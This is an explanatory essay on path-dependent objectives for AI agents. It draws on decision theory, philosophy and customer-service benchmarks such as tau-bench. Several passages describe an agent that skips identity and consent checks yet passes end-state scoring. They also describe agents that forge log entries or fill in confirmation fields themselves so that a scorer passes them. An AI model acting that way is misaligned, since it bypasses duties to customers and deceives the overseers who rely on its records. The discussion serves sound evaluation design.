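# Path dependence in agent outcomes: when the route to an end state changes its worth

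## What does it mean for two runs to end alike but differ in worth?

Path dependence in agent outcomes means that the worth of what an agent did depends on both the route it took and the situation it left behind. The subject belongs to both decision theory, the study of rational choice, and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from numerical scores. It has become a practical concern with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by calling software tools. Economists use "path dependence" to mean that remote and even chance events can determine which outcome an economy gets locked into, as David (1985) described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The sensitivity of a trained model to its training history is also a separate idea.

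For example, a shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds and require it to verify the customer's identity, then get the customer's explicit confirmation, and only then issue the refund. In run A the agent follows these steps. In run B it issues the refund without either check. In both runs the person asking is the real customer, wants the refund and is entitled to it, so the final account balance is the same. But run B breaks two rules, and the agent would have refunded an impostor just as easily.

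The example resembles a real test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent under test has access to the shop's database. Under the retail rules, the agent must establish who the customer is by email, or by name and zip code, and get an explicit "yes" before any action that changes the database. The software enforces only some of these rules. For instance, the published code of the tool for exchanging items checks that the order exists, that its status is "delivered" and that the new items are available, but not that the customer agreed. The requirement to ask appears only in the written instructions, so an agent can make the exchange without asking.

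### The basic terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, at some chosen level of detail. In the refund example, the state might be just the account balance, and the actions are verifying, asking for confirmation and refunding. A run is the whole sequence of states and actions, *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on, up to the end state, where the run stops. Papers often call a run a trajectory or a history, and the end state a terminal state.

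A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each situation, possibly with some randomness. "Always verify first" is part of one policy, and "refund on request" is another. (Customer-service research, including the work of Yao and colleagues, also uses "policy" for the company's own rules, which is an unrelated meaning.)

An objective is whatever ranks runs from better to worse. Reinforcement learning usually uses a reward, a number the agent receives after each action, and ranks runs by their return, the sum of those numbers. With discounting, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less and the return becomes *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + ….

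Suppose the shop gives 1 point when the correct refund goes through and nothing for any other step. Without discounting, both runs score 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, run A scores 0.81 because its refund goes through on the third step, while run B still scores 1. Although the points depend only on the refund, discounting gives run B the higher score because skipping the checks is quicker. If the shop also deducts 5 points for an unchecked refund and doesn't discount, run A scores higher, 1 to −4.

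| Objective | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for the correct refund | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1 point for the correct refund, minus 5 if unchecked | 1 | −4 |

The penalty complicates the choice of what to include in the state. A process has the Markov property when the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. If the state is only the account balance, changes in the balance meet this condition, since a refund of $54 adds $54 whatever came before. But the penalty can't be computed from the balance, which doesn't show whether a check took place. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, defines a state as the function of history that is necessary and sufficient for computing rewards, constraints and the next state. By that definition, the balance alone is not a sufficient state for a shop that cares about its checks.

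The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. The reward depends on the history, but it becomes Markov again if the state also records the outstanding request. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes a current version of this remedy, the reward machine, which is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment and summarises the history. The reward then depends only on the states of the environment and the machine. For customer-service agents, *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) separates the database from the session, which includes whether the customer has passed authentication.

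Whether two runs "end in the same state" depends on what the description of the state includes. Runs A and B end alike if the state is just the balance, but differently if it also records which checks the agent made before it paid. That record has to capture the order of events, because two plain markers for "verified" and "confirmed" would be the same after run A as after a run in which the agent refunded first and checked afterwards. Formally, path dependence disappears if the state contains the entire history, since no two different runs then end alike. But putting history into the state doesn't make it matter any less, and someone still has to decide which parts to include. The useful comparison is therefore between runs that end alike in the description the scorer uses, which for a refund is normally the shop's database.

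### Scoring only the end state

End-state scoring judges a run only by its final state. A path-dependent objective can rank two runs differently even if they share a start state and an end state, while a path-oblivious objective treats all such runs as equally good. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, illustrate the contrast with sport. They suggest that chess, tennis and freestyle swimming are about the result, whereas judges in gymnastics, figure skating and diving mark how the athlete performs. Swimming fits only if the state includes the elapsed time, since all the swimmers finish in the same place. They also prove a test for path-obliviousness, which checks whether a run's worth always equals the difference between a number assigned to its end state and one assigned to its start state.

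A path-dependent objective need not be a sum of rewards. Powell mentions objectives that depend on the best or worst performance in any single period, which a sum over periods cannot reproduce. A shop that judged each conversation by the most money it had at risk at any point would have such an objective.

Most tests of customer-service agents score mainly the end state. Yao and colleagues give a run 1 if the final database is identical to the target and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, such as the price "54.04". Otherwise the run gets 0. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) leaves out the message check and compares only end states.

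Comparing two databases takes a computer almost no time and requires no judgement about tone, intention or whether a step was reasonable. *Counsel* (2026) says the method measures objectively and programmatically whether the customer's request went through. The comparison also doesn't rely on what the agent says it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent may tell a customer a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

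Scoring the final database takes little effort, but preparing the tasks takes more. Yao and colleagues had to write each customer's instructions so that the shop's rules allowed only one correct final database. If the instructions left out the customer's preferred payment method, for example, an agent could follow the rules in two conversations and still leave the money in different places. To find such gaps, they ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. After this preparation, two people who disagree about how well an agent spoke to a customer can still agree on whether it passed.

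Grading the end state also leaves agents free to choose their method. Anthropic reports that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee, and advises that grading the product is often better than grading the path. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for coding agents. Rewarding intermediate steps is also risky, because a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may capture many and lose the game.

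This freedom covers only the route, so a target state fixed in advance can be as rigid as a list of required steps. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking task, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's rules and a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had in mind, but the test scored it as a failure.

I think the case for letting an agent choose its own route is strong for methods but weak for duties. When the agent processes a refund, it doesn't matter whether it looks up the order before or after the customer's profile. The identity check is a duty, because the shop did not include it as just one of several ways to get the balance right.

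Anthropic's own sketch of a refund test reflects this. It checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, but also requires a call to the identity-verification tool, which run B would never make. Google also wants the outcome-based check to cover whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. Both companies argue against a fixed script, but their checks still consider how the agent reached the outcome.

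A pure end-state score can't capture that distinction. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could return an item without the customer's confirmation and still receive full marks, which is almost exactly what happens in run B. Cao and colleagues call such a result a corrupt success, meaning that the agent reaches the correct end state but violates a rule it had to follow.

### The worth of a run and the choice of the next action

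Under some objectives, the route an agent took affects how good the run was but not what the agent should do next. These two effects are easy to confuse.

In the example with the 5-point penalty, suppose the agent has time for one more action after the refund. It can close the conversation, worth 0 points, or help with another order, worth 1 point. These options bring the total to 1 or 2 after run A, and to −4 or −3 after run B. Run B's total is 5 points lower with either option, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice, and the agent should help with the other order in both cases.

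Suppose the shop adds a third option, reporting the refund to a supervisor. A report earns 2 points if the agent skipped the checks and loses 1 point if there was nothing to report. After run A, helping with the other order is still best, with a total of 2 against 0 for reporting. After run B, reporting is best, with a total of −2 against −3 for helping. The balance is the same after both runs, but the best next action differs, so an agent that sees only the balance cannot choose well. Similarly, the coffee robot standing at the office door with a cup in its hand needs to know whether anyone asked for coffee. Bacchus and colleagues therefore let policies respond to whole histories when rewards depend on history.

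In an example from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, an agent can reach a middle state by either of two routes and go on from there to either of two final states. The standard axioms of expected utility, which require only certain kinds of consistency in preferences over gambles, allow the agent to prefer one final state if it took the first route and the other if it took the second. The agent then has to consult its past before it moves. To rule this out, they add an axiom of memorylessness, which requires that if one future is better than another from a given state, it stays better whatever run led to that state. An agent that satisfies the axiom can choose without remembering how it arrived. The axiom still permits one route into the middle state to be worth more than the other, so memoryless choice is compatible with a path-dependent objective.

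The converse does hold, provided the state contains everything that helps to predict the future. Two runs that have reached the same state from the same start then have the same chance of each end state after any given next action. If the objective is path-oblivious, each end state is also worth the same in both runs, so their options rank identically. If the best next action differs between them, the objective must therefore be path-dependent.

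The condition matters because the past can also be evidence. A customer who has failed the identity check twice may have the same balance as one who has not yet tried it. An agent should be slower to pay the first customer, even if its objective concerns only where the money ends up, because the failures make fraud more likely. Powell handles such cases by including the agent's beliefs in the state, alongside physical quantities and other known facts. Once the state includes the suspicion of fraud, the two customers are in different states, so treating them differently does not show whether the agent values one route above another.

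## Can the same end state really be worth more by one route than by another?

A sceptic could deny the refund example's assumption that run B is worse than run A even though the money reached the right person. The sceptic might argue that identity checks are useful because they stop money going to impostors, and this time there was no impostor. The shop still has good reason to prefer agents that always check, since it can't tell in advance who is honest. But that is a reason to prefer a policy, and it doesn't show that anything went wrong in run B.

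Answering the sceptic is easier with cases where the route seems to matter even though it neither causes nor prevents a bad ending.

### Cases in which the route matters

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) imagines a guest at a garden party who can easily tell which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted to sit there if the host insisted, but when left to choose, the guest takes a plainer chair.

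A guest who likes the best chair most but passes it up looks inconsistent if the outcome is only who ends up in which chair. Sen calls the final result alone a culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led there, such as who did the choosing. The guest most prefers being given the best chair by the host, then having a plainer one, then grabbing the best one. That ranking is consistent, so the guest may still be picking the best option available. Sen concludes that a theory of maximising can accommodate preferences about the process, but that some regularities in standard models of choice need significant modification. In those models, for instance, a person's ranking of chairs would normally stay the same whoever does the choosing.

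The example doesn't yet refute the sceptic, because the guest may only be worried about what the others will think tomorrow, which is a concern about a later state. To remove that worry, suppose the other guests will all believe that the host insisted, whatever really happened. Some people would then take the chair, which suggests that they cared about their reputation. Others would still leave it, and for them the process itself matters.

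In *On "Consequentialism" and the Capability Approach*, Qizilbash (2021) recounts another, weightier case from Sen. Two people are equally ill-nourished, but one is fasting or on hunger strike and the other is starving through no choice of their own. The capability approach, Sen's framework for judging how well off people are, considers what they are free to do as well as what they achieve, and only the person who is fasting could have eaten. This difference is in the options each person had, so it isn't quite a difference in the order of events, but a doctor who recorded only body weight would still miss it.

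In political philosophy, Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gave history a much larger role. Nozick contrasted end-state principles, under which the justice of a distribution depends on who has how much now, with historical principles, under which it also depends on how the distribution came about. People in prison have very little, for example, but hardly anyone would judge whether that is just without asking what they did. On Nozick's own theory, people are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received through a fair transfer, and past injustices should be corrected. If two towns had identical lists of who owns what, but one list resulted from gifts and sales and the other from theft, only the first town would therefore be just. Qizilbash notes that Sen associated both Nozick and Karl Marx with views concerned with how the current state of affairs arose.

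The two towns also differ in what should happen next. After the party, nobody owes anyone a chair, but the victims of theft have a claim to get their property back. A reader can accept this without accepting Nozick's whole theory. Someone who thinks a fair society must also prevent poverty, for example, will consider the current distribution as well as how it came about.

Run B is partly like the chair example. The customer wanted the refund and made that decision in run A, but in run B the agent made it for them. The shop may reasonably think that customers should decide for themselves even when the agent guesses right.

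None of these cases proves that the route can change what an end state is worth. Each holds the end state fixed and relies on the reader to see that the outcomes still differ in worth, which an end-state theorist can deny. Most objections, however, accept that the cases differ in worth and try to locate the difference in the end state.

### Different routes leave different records

Nozick's two towns may have the same list of owners, but the town with the thefts probably also has broken locks, police reports and people who remember the burglaries. Events leave many records, such as memories, bank statements and server logs, and it would be practically impossible to alter them all consistently without anyone noticing. Suppose someone also wrote down every event in a logbook as it happened. Any preference about the route could then be restated as a preference about what the logbook contains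 at the end. If this is right, two different routes never lead to exactly the same state, and we don't need a path-dependent objective to explain why one route is worth more.

Physics seems to support the objection. If the laws of nature are deterministic in both directions of time, then the exact state of the universe at midnight on 1 January 2050 fixes everything that happened before it. Ranking complete states at that moment would then be equivalent to ranking complete histories up to it.

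This is logically correct but hard to use. Suppose an agent prefers to tell the truth right now. Restated as a preference about 2050, this would concern the exact arrangement of an astronomical number of particles, and nobody could write it down or check whether it held. It also wouldn't help anyone predict what the agent does. An agent that cares about the world in ten years will usually gather money and influence along the way, whatever it wants the world to be like. The truthful agent has no such reason to gather them, so it would be misleading to describe it as steering towards a distant arrangement of particles.

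The logbook is a more practical idea, and its value depends on whether the agent can tamper with it. Suppose the shop keeps a log of identity checks and scores each run by what the log contains at the end. An agent could issue the refund without a check and then add a false entry. A log can also lose a true one:

| Run | Did the check happen? | Does the log contain it? | Scored by the log | Scored by the event |
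|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Good | Good |
| A, but the entry is lost | Yes | No | Bad | Good |
| B | No | No | Bad | Bad |
| B, with a false entry | No | Yes | Good | Bad |

An agent that cares about the log would be content with the false entry, but an agent that cares about the check would not. The two agents want different things, even if they behave the same way while the log is accurate.

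If the log is perfect and nobody can alter it, only the rows in which the log matches the event can occur, and the two ways of scoring always give the same result. But then it makes little sense to say that the agent cares about the final state *instead of* the history, because the log is how the designers made the agent care about the history.

Records are evidence of the route, and a good record lets a scorer that looks only at the end state judge what happened earlier. But records aren't what makes one route better than another, since adding the missing entry afterwards wouldn't fix what was wrong with run B.

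Traces that matter in themselves are an exception. Someone who remembers a burglary may be frightened at night, and that fear is part of the present state of the town. An end-state theorist can count it without mentioning the past. But such traces account for only part of the difference between the towns, because the stolen goods would still belong to their former owners if everybody forgot the thefts.

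### Counting the history as part of the outcome

The end-state theorist can also include the history in the outcome directly, without relying on records. "A refund after both checks" and "a refund after no checks" would then be different outcomes, and run A would be better because its outcome is better. Sen's comprehensive outcomes work like this.

Much of the resulting disagreement is about words. Consequentialism is roughly the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, and Qizilbash shows how far the label depends on what counts as an outcome. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual interests into a collective judgement, a framework is consequentialist if it uses only information about outcomes. Whether Sen's capability approach meets this definition depends on whether "outcome" means a comprehensive or a culmination outcome. In 2000, the economist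 Kotaro Suzumura described the approach as working within the boundary of consequentialism, but in a later paper he described it as resting on a non-consequentialist basis.

Philosophers call this general manoeuvre consequentializing. They take a moral theory that contains duties and rank outcomes so that the acts the theory permits always come out best. For a duty to keep promises, the ranking would treat a broken promise as a bad feature of the outcome. This is easy enough in simple cases, but some duties need an unusual ranking.

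In the refund example, suppose every unchecked refund counts for −5, and an agent could prevent two other agents from each making one by making one itself. Making the refund leads to a total of −5 and refusing leads to −10, so the best outcome requires the agent to break the rule. But the rule was to verify *before you refund*, not to minimise the number of unchecked refunds in the world. Nozick called such rules side constraints, because they limit what someone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer violations.

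The ranking reproduces the constraint only if it is relative to the agent. If only the agent's own violations count, making the refund scores −5 and refusing scores 0, so the agent refuses. The same problem returns if making one unchecked refund today would prevent the agent from making two tomorrow, so the ranking must then be relative to the time as well. The rule can still be written as a ranking of outcomes, but different agents, or one agent on different days, will rank the same outcomes differently.

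Supporters of consequentializing say that putting rival theories in a common format makes their differences easier to see. Critics reply that the format gets the explanation backwards, since the outcome with the broken promise ranks low only because breaking promises is wrong. Whether the route matters doesn't depend on who is right. Both sides agree that two histories with the same final result can rank differently, which is all a path-dependent objective requires.

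A more serious worry is that, once the history can count as part of the outcome, there may be no principled limit on what else can. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) sets out the problem using an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a circle, which violates transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

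Maurice's reasons make sense, so many philosophers would rather redescribe his options than call him irrational. They split "home" into two outcomes, staying home with cowardice and staying home without it. His ranking is then no longer circular. From best to worst, it runs home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

But the same trick works for anybody. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, and his only reason is that he hates certain companies when he sees them next to certain others. Herb can split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and his cycle disappears too. If people may split outcomes however they like, no set of preferences can violate the transitivity requirement.

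Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, which he calls a justifier. Equivalently, we can allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may count it as a difference. Herb has no comparable reason, so his two kinds of Fiat shares are the same outcome and his preferences remain circular.

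In the refund case, this supports the earlier distinction between duties and methods. A skipped identity check is a reason to prefer one run to another, so it is part of the outcome, but the order in which the agent looks things up is not.

But many decision theorists can't accept Broome's principle. They follow David Hume in holding that no single preference is irrational and that people go wrong only by having preferences that conflict. The principle would require them to decide which preferences are reasonable before they could test whether a set of them is consistent.

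Filipović also doubts that anyone can say in general what a justifier is. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice but knows that, if he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for turning down the real ones. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to explain why Herb's hatred of certain pairings isn't. To rule out feeling silly, one would already need to know that Maurice's preference is unreasonable, which the principle was supposed to help decide.

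Dreier's test is to ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering or "home, when Rome was the only alternative", which avoids judging his reasons. Nobody could face this choice, because staying at home when mountaineering is on offer means turning it down. But Maurice can say which he would like more, and if it is home, that supports his claim that he cares about how he came to be there. The test relies on his sincerity, though, and an equally sincere Herb would presumably pass a similar one. Filipović finds none of the proposed limits satisfactory. He suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some domains and not in others.

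These difficulties are serious for any attempt to define rationality by consistency alone, but much less so for the shop. The shop has already decided that identity checks and customer consent matter, and isn't trying to derive its duties from the logic of preference. It therefore has a list of justifiers, even if no philosopher can give a general definition.

### If any history can count, does every behaviour make sense?

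AI safety researchers have a related dispute about what happens when preferences can range over whole histories. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argues that agents with inconsistent preferences defeat themselves. He imagines a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The restaurant then offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and later the onion with mushroom, both for free. The customer accepts each offer and ends up with mushroom again, a penny poorer.

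The customer now has the original mushroom slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would have done strictly better. The customer could have kept the mushroom slice and the penny. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump and use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

But the argument works only if the customer cares about the pizza. Suppose the customer has no interest in toppings and simply enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. If each trip gives the customer a penny's worth of pleasure, a circuit of three trips brings three pennies' worth for a price of one, so going round again is worthwhile rather than self-defeating. An observer who saw only the orders and the payments could not tell this customer from the confused one.

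*Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) points out that every agent maximises some utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome or, in this case, to each history. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives an agent 1 point at each step if it does what the policy would do given the history so far, and 0 if it does anything else. The policy earns the full point at every step, so nothing can beat it. This is true of a robot that only twitches, a refund agent that always checks and a refund agent that never does.

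The construction needs a small change if runs can have different lengths, because an agent could then earn more by deviating from the policy than by following it. A policy that ends the run after three steps earns 3 points, but an agent that follows it for two steps, deviates on the third and then follows it for ten more earns 12. Giving no points after the first deviation fixes this, since the deviating agent then earns only 2.

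Shah's construction takes the problem of Herb's shares to its limit. Herb splits one outcome in two according to the alternative he turned down. Shah's construction treats every sequence of events as a separate outcome, then gives the highest rank to whatever the agent actually did.

Some researchers had argued from theorems about rational choice that a sufficiently intelligent system must act like an agent pursuing a goal, which could make it dangerous if the goal was even slightly wrong. Shah replied that the theorems alone can't establish this, since behaviour without any recognisable goal also satisfies them. The best-known theorem, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, mostly concerns choices between gambles. If the agent knows exactly what will follow from each action, the theorem requires only a transitive ranking of outcomes, and anyone can supply one by putting the agent's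 chosen history at the top.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021), a reply to Shah, nevertheless accepts that this kind of freedom is common in ordinary life. A passenger who flies out and back ends up at home with less money, but would not be troubled if, as AI Impacts imagines, the airline boasted of having pumped money out of them, because they were paying for the trip. Consistency constrains behaviour only in combination with what an agent cares about.

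This point doesn't really apply to the particular cases in Yudkowsky's essay, because he states what the agent cares about. In one example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. She has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, which Yudkowsky calls a mistake *if* apples have any positive value to her. In another example, a hospital administrator must price lives consistently, but Yudkowsky explicitly assumes that the administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. The difficulty arises when someone drops the assumption about what the agent wants and treats the conclusion as true of all intelligent agents.

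### Which restrictions make the argument work again?

The simplest remedy is to allow preferences about the final state only. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves that this has real consequences in a world without chance, where each state and action fix the next state. To illustrate the proof, suppose the pizza customer can swap any of the three slices for any other at every step for free, and only the last slice counts. The customer always swaps mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom.

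At the final swap, a customer who holds mushroom could finish with any of the three slices and picks pineapple, so no slice can be better than pineapple. A customer who holds pineapple picks onion, so no slice can be better than onion, and the same reasoning applies to mushroom. All three slices must therefore be equally good, and swapping in circles is optimal only for someone who has no preference about the final slice. Such a customer wastes money by paying even a penny for a swap.

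The theorem generalises this reasoning. A policy is inconsistent about two final states if, when both are within reach, it sometimes leads to one and sometimes to the other. If the policy is optimal, those two states must be equally valuable. When such inconsistencies connect all the final states, directly or through a chain, the policy can be optimal only if every final state has the same value, so its behaviour doesn't fit any preference for some final states over others.

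The result no longer holds if rewards may also arrive along the way. Whatever the policy does at each step can then be rewarded by enough to outweigh everything that follows, so every policy is optimal for some set of rewards. The article compares this with electric fields. A physicist could produce any field by placing charges in the right positions, but only certain fields can occur in empty space, away from the charges. Similarly, consistency constrains an agent most when its goals lie far from its present actions.

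Preferences can have content without being about end states. Suppose someone likes to wear green shirts at weekends and red shirts on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and Monday. By Monday evening this person has the same red shirt as on Friday and $2 less, but they have not been money-pumped, because they wore the colour they wanted every day.

But now suppose that, for next Monday, the same person prefers a yellow shirt to a red one, green to yellow, and red to green. They hold a ticket for a red shirt that day, exchange it for a yellow ticket, then exchange that for a green one, and then pay $1 to get the red ticket back. Monday will be the same as it would have been without any trades, except that they have $1 less. If they care only about what they wear each day and how much money they have, the trades were a mistake by their own standards.

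These preferences are about the route, since they concern the whole sequence of days. The mistake is possible because they don't depend on the trades themselves. In general, preferences about histories can rule out some behaviour as long as only a limited list of features counts and "doing what I did" isn't on it.

It also helps to know *how much* a feature matters. If the pizza customer gets only a fifth of a penny's worth of pleasure from each trip to the kitchen, a circuit of three trips brings 0.6 pennies' worth of pleasure but costs a penny. The customer loses 0.4 of a penny on each circuit, even though the pleasure comes entirely from the route.

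Simplicity is another possible limit on utility functions. An agent that chooses between 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, and an arbitrary utility function could assign each of them an unrelated number. No designer could write out all those numbers, and for longer runs no physical machine could store them. Real agents must therefore have preferences that can be described compactly, such as "5 points off for each unchecked refund". This makes the strangest utility functions unlikely, but some odd preferences, such as enjoying seeing the waiter run, are also short enough to remain possible.

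Training can also limit preferences. Developers who grade an AI system on later results will tend to remove behaviour that goes round in circles and wastes resources, even if some utility function could justify it. This is a reasonable argument for expecting such systems to act as if they cared about end states. But the argument depends on how developers train AI, so a theorem about consistency can't establish it, and it would not apply in the same way if developers also graded the route.

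### The same state under which description?

Each objection depends on how we describe the end state. The two towns match if we list only their property, but differ if we describe their physical condition completely. Maurice's two ways of staying at home match if we record only his travel, but differ if we describe his character. Runs A and B also match under one description and differ under another.

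Whether a preference is about a state or a route depends on the length of a time step as much as on the level of detail. If each step is one lesson, a pupil who likes history lessons has a preference about a state, while a pupil who likes evenly spaced breaks has a preference about the order of states. With shorter steps, the history lesson might itself be a route through states such as the Iron Age and the 21st century. Someone planning a whole school year might use steps of a day, and the preference for evenly spaced breaks would then be about a state.

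The proof of the toy theorem also relies on a fixed description. In the discussion below *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a commenter objects that anything counts as an optimiser under some way of encoding its effects. Another replies that no physical system could use most of those encodings, so they can be ignored. That limits the choice, but many usable descriptions remain, and people with different purposes will choose different ones.

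An AI agent may also use a different description from the one its designers intended. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, construct their own states, which may never have the Markov property that the standard theory assumes. As a result, two situations that the designers regard as different could look the same to the agent, or the reverse. If the shop's scorer distinguishes a verified customer from an unverified one but the agent's internal state does not, the agent can't reliably act on the difference.

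The original question is still meaningful. Once someone has fixed a description, whether two runs end alike under it is a factual matter, and we can still ask separately whether the runs are equally good.

A scorer that compares a run with a target state can't include every detail in its description of that state, because different runs need to be able to reach it. If the description included every message and the time at which the agent sent it, almost no run would match, and the agent couldn't choose its own method. The description therefore has to leave out some information, and the scoring is reliable only if that information doesn't matter.

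The shop can apply Broome's principle by listing the differences between two runs that receive the same score and deciding whether any of them is a good reason to prefer one run. For example, the final database in Yao and colleagues' test doesn't show whether the customer agreed to an exchange before it happened, so a shop that cares about consent needs a description that includes this.

The customer's own message is better evidence of confirmation than a "customer confirmed" field that the agent fills in, because the agent can't edit the message. An agent that skipped the question can still write "yes" in the field, and the scorer will again treat the two runs as equal.

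## When does the end state settle the worth of a run?

Once the shop has decided what to include in its description of a state, whether the route matters becomes a mathematical question. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh answer it by starting with weak requirements on preferences and adding stronger ones. Under the weakest requirements, describing an agent's preferences can take a separate number for every possible run. By the time the strongest are added, one number for every state is enough, so the route no longer matters.

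### From preferences over runs to rewards

They start from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, whose four axioms concern preferences over gambles. Here the prizes are whole runs, so a gamble might be a coin toss between run A and run B. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them, and transitivity rules out circular preferences. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Independence requires that an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers it when both carry the same chance, say 30%, of getting Z instead.

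If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give every run a number, its utility *u*, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the axioms don't connect the utility of one run to that of another. A run could have a utility of 10, and the same run with one more step could have a utility of −400, so the best next action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

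Memorylessness, the requirement that the ranking of futures from a state is the same whatever run led there, creates such a connection. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that utility then takes the form

*u*(*t*, then the rest) = *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) × *u*(the rest),

where *t* is the first step, *r*(*t*) is its reward and *m*(*t*) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The proof is short. The agent must rank the futures after step *t* exactly as it would rank them on their own. Two utility scales that represent the same preferences can differ only in their zero and their unit, so *r*(*t*) accounts for the shift in the zero and *m*(*t*) for the change of unit.

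Suppose the shop treats "check, then refund" and "refund unchecked" as single actions that lead to the same state. As before, they are worth 1 and −4, and the agent can then help with another order for 1 point or close the conversation for 0. Now suppose the shop applies a multiplier of one half to any work that follows an unchecked refund. Helping is then worth half a point, which is still better than closing. The multiplier changes how much is at stake in the rest of the run but not which option is best, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it made the refund.

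The next axiom, additivity, removes the multiplier. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that it is hard to interpret, but they offer a simpler condition that has the same effect when combined with memorylessness. Under this condition, if two runs pass through the same state, a coin toss between them must be exactly as good as a coin toss between the two runs formed by swapping their continuations from that state.

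The shop can test its scoring this way. One toss gives either a checked refund followed by help (2 points) or an unchecked refund followed by closing (−4 points), for an average of −1. After the swap, the toss gives either a checked refund followed by closing (1 point) or an unchecked refund followed by help (−3 points), again averaging −1. Under the half-credit rule, the −3 becomes −3.5 and the second average falls to −1.25. The shop would then prefer help to follow the checked refund, which an additive objective doesn't allow. With additivity, every multiplier can be set to 1, and the worth of a run is the sum of its Markov rewards.

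A discount factor is also a multiplier, with the same value at every step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh leave it out of their definition but note that giving each run an extra chance of stopping at every step imitates it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) instead builds it into a single axiom, which requires that putting the same step *t* before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. The axiom becomes additivity if the factor is always 1, and memorylessness if it can be any number from 0 upwards. Some objectives about the route violate all of these conditions, and no Markov reward can express them.

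### When only the two ends count

The last axiom is path-obliviousness. In its formal version, comparisons between gambles must stay the same if we replace the runs with others that have the same chances of reaching each end state. It follows that any two runs with the same start state and end state are equally good. The worth of a run then becomes

*u*(run) = φ(end state) − φ(start state),

where φ is a potential function, which gives every state a number.

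| Requirement | Worth of a run | Can two routes between the same states differ in worth? | Can the best next action depend on the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only | Any number | Yes | Yes |
| Memorylessness | *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) × *u*(the rest) | Yes | No |
| Additivity | *r*(*t*) + *u*(the rest) | Yes | No |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) | No | No |

If every run starts in the same state, φ(start) is the same for all of them and only the end state affects the ranking. Comparing a shop's final database with a target fits this form, with a potential of 1 for the target and 0 for every other database. The start matters when runs begin in different states. If an agent finds the database already correct and does nothing, its end state has a potential of 1, but the run is worth 0 because it started in that same state.

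Path-obliviousness implies additivity, which means that the utility of a run is the sum of the utilities of its parts. To construct φ in the proof, we choose a reference state *s*₀ and set its potential to 0. For any other state *s*, we define φ(*s*) as the utility of a run from *s*₀ to *s*. Any such run will do, since they are all equally good.

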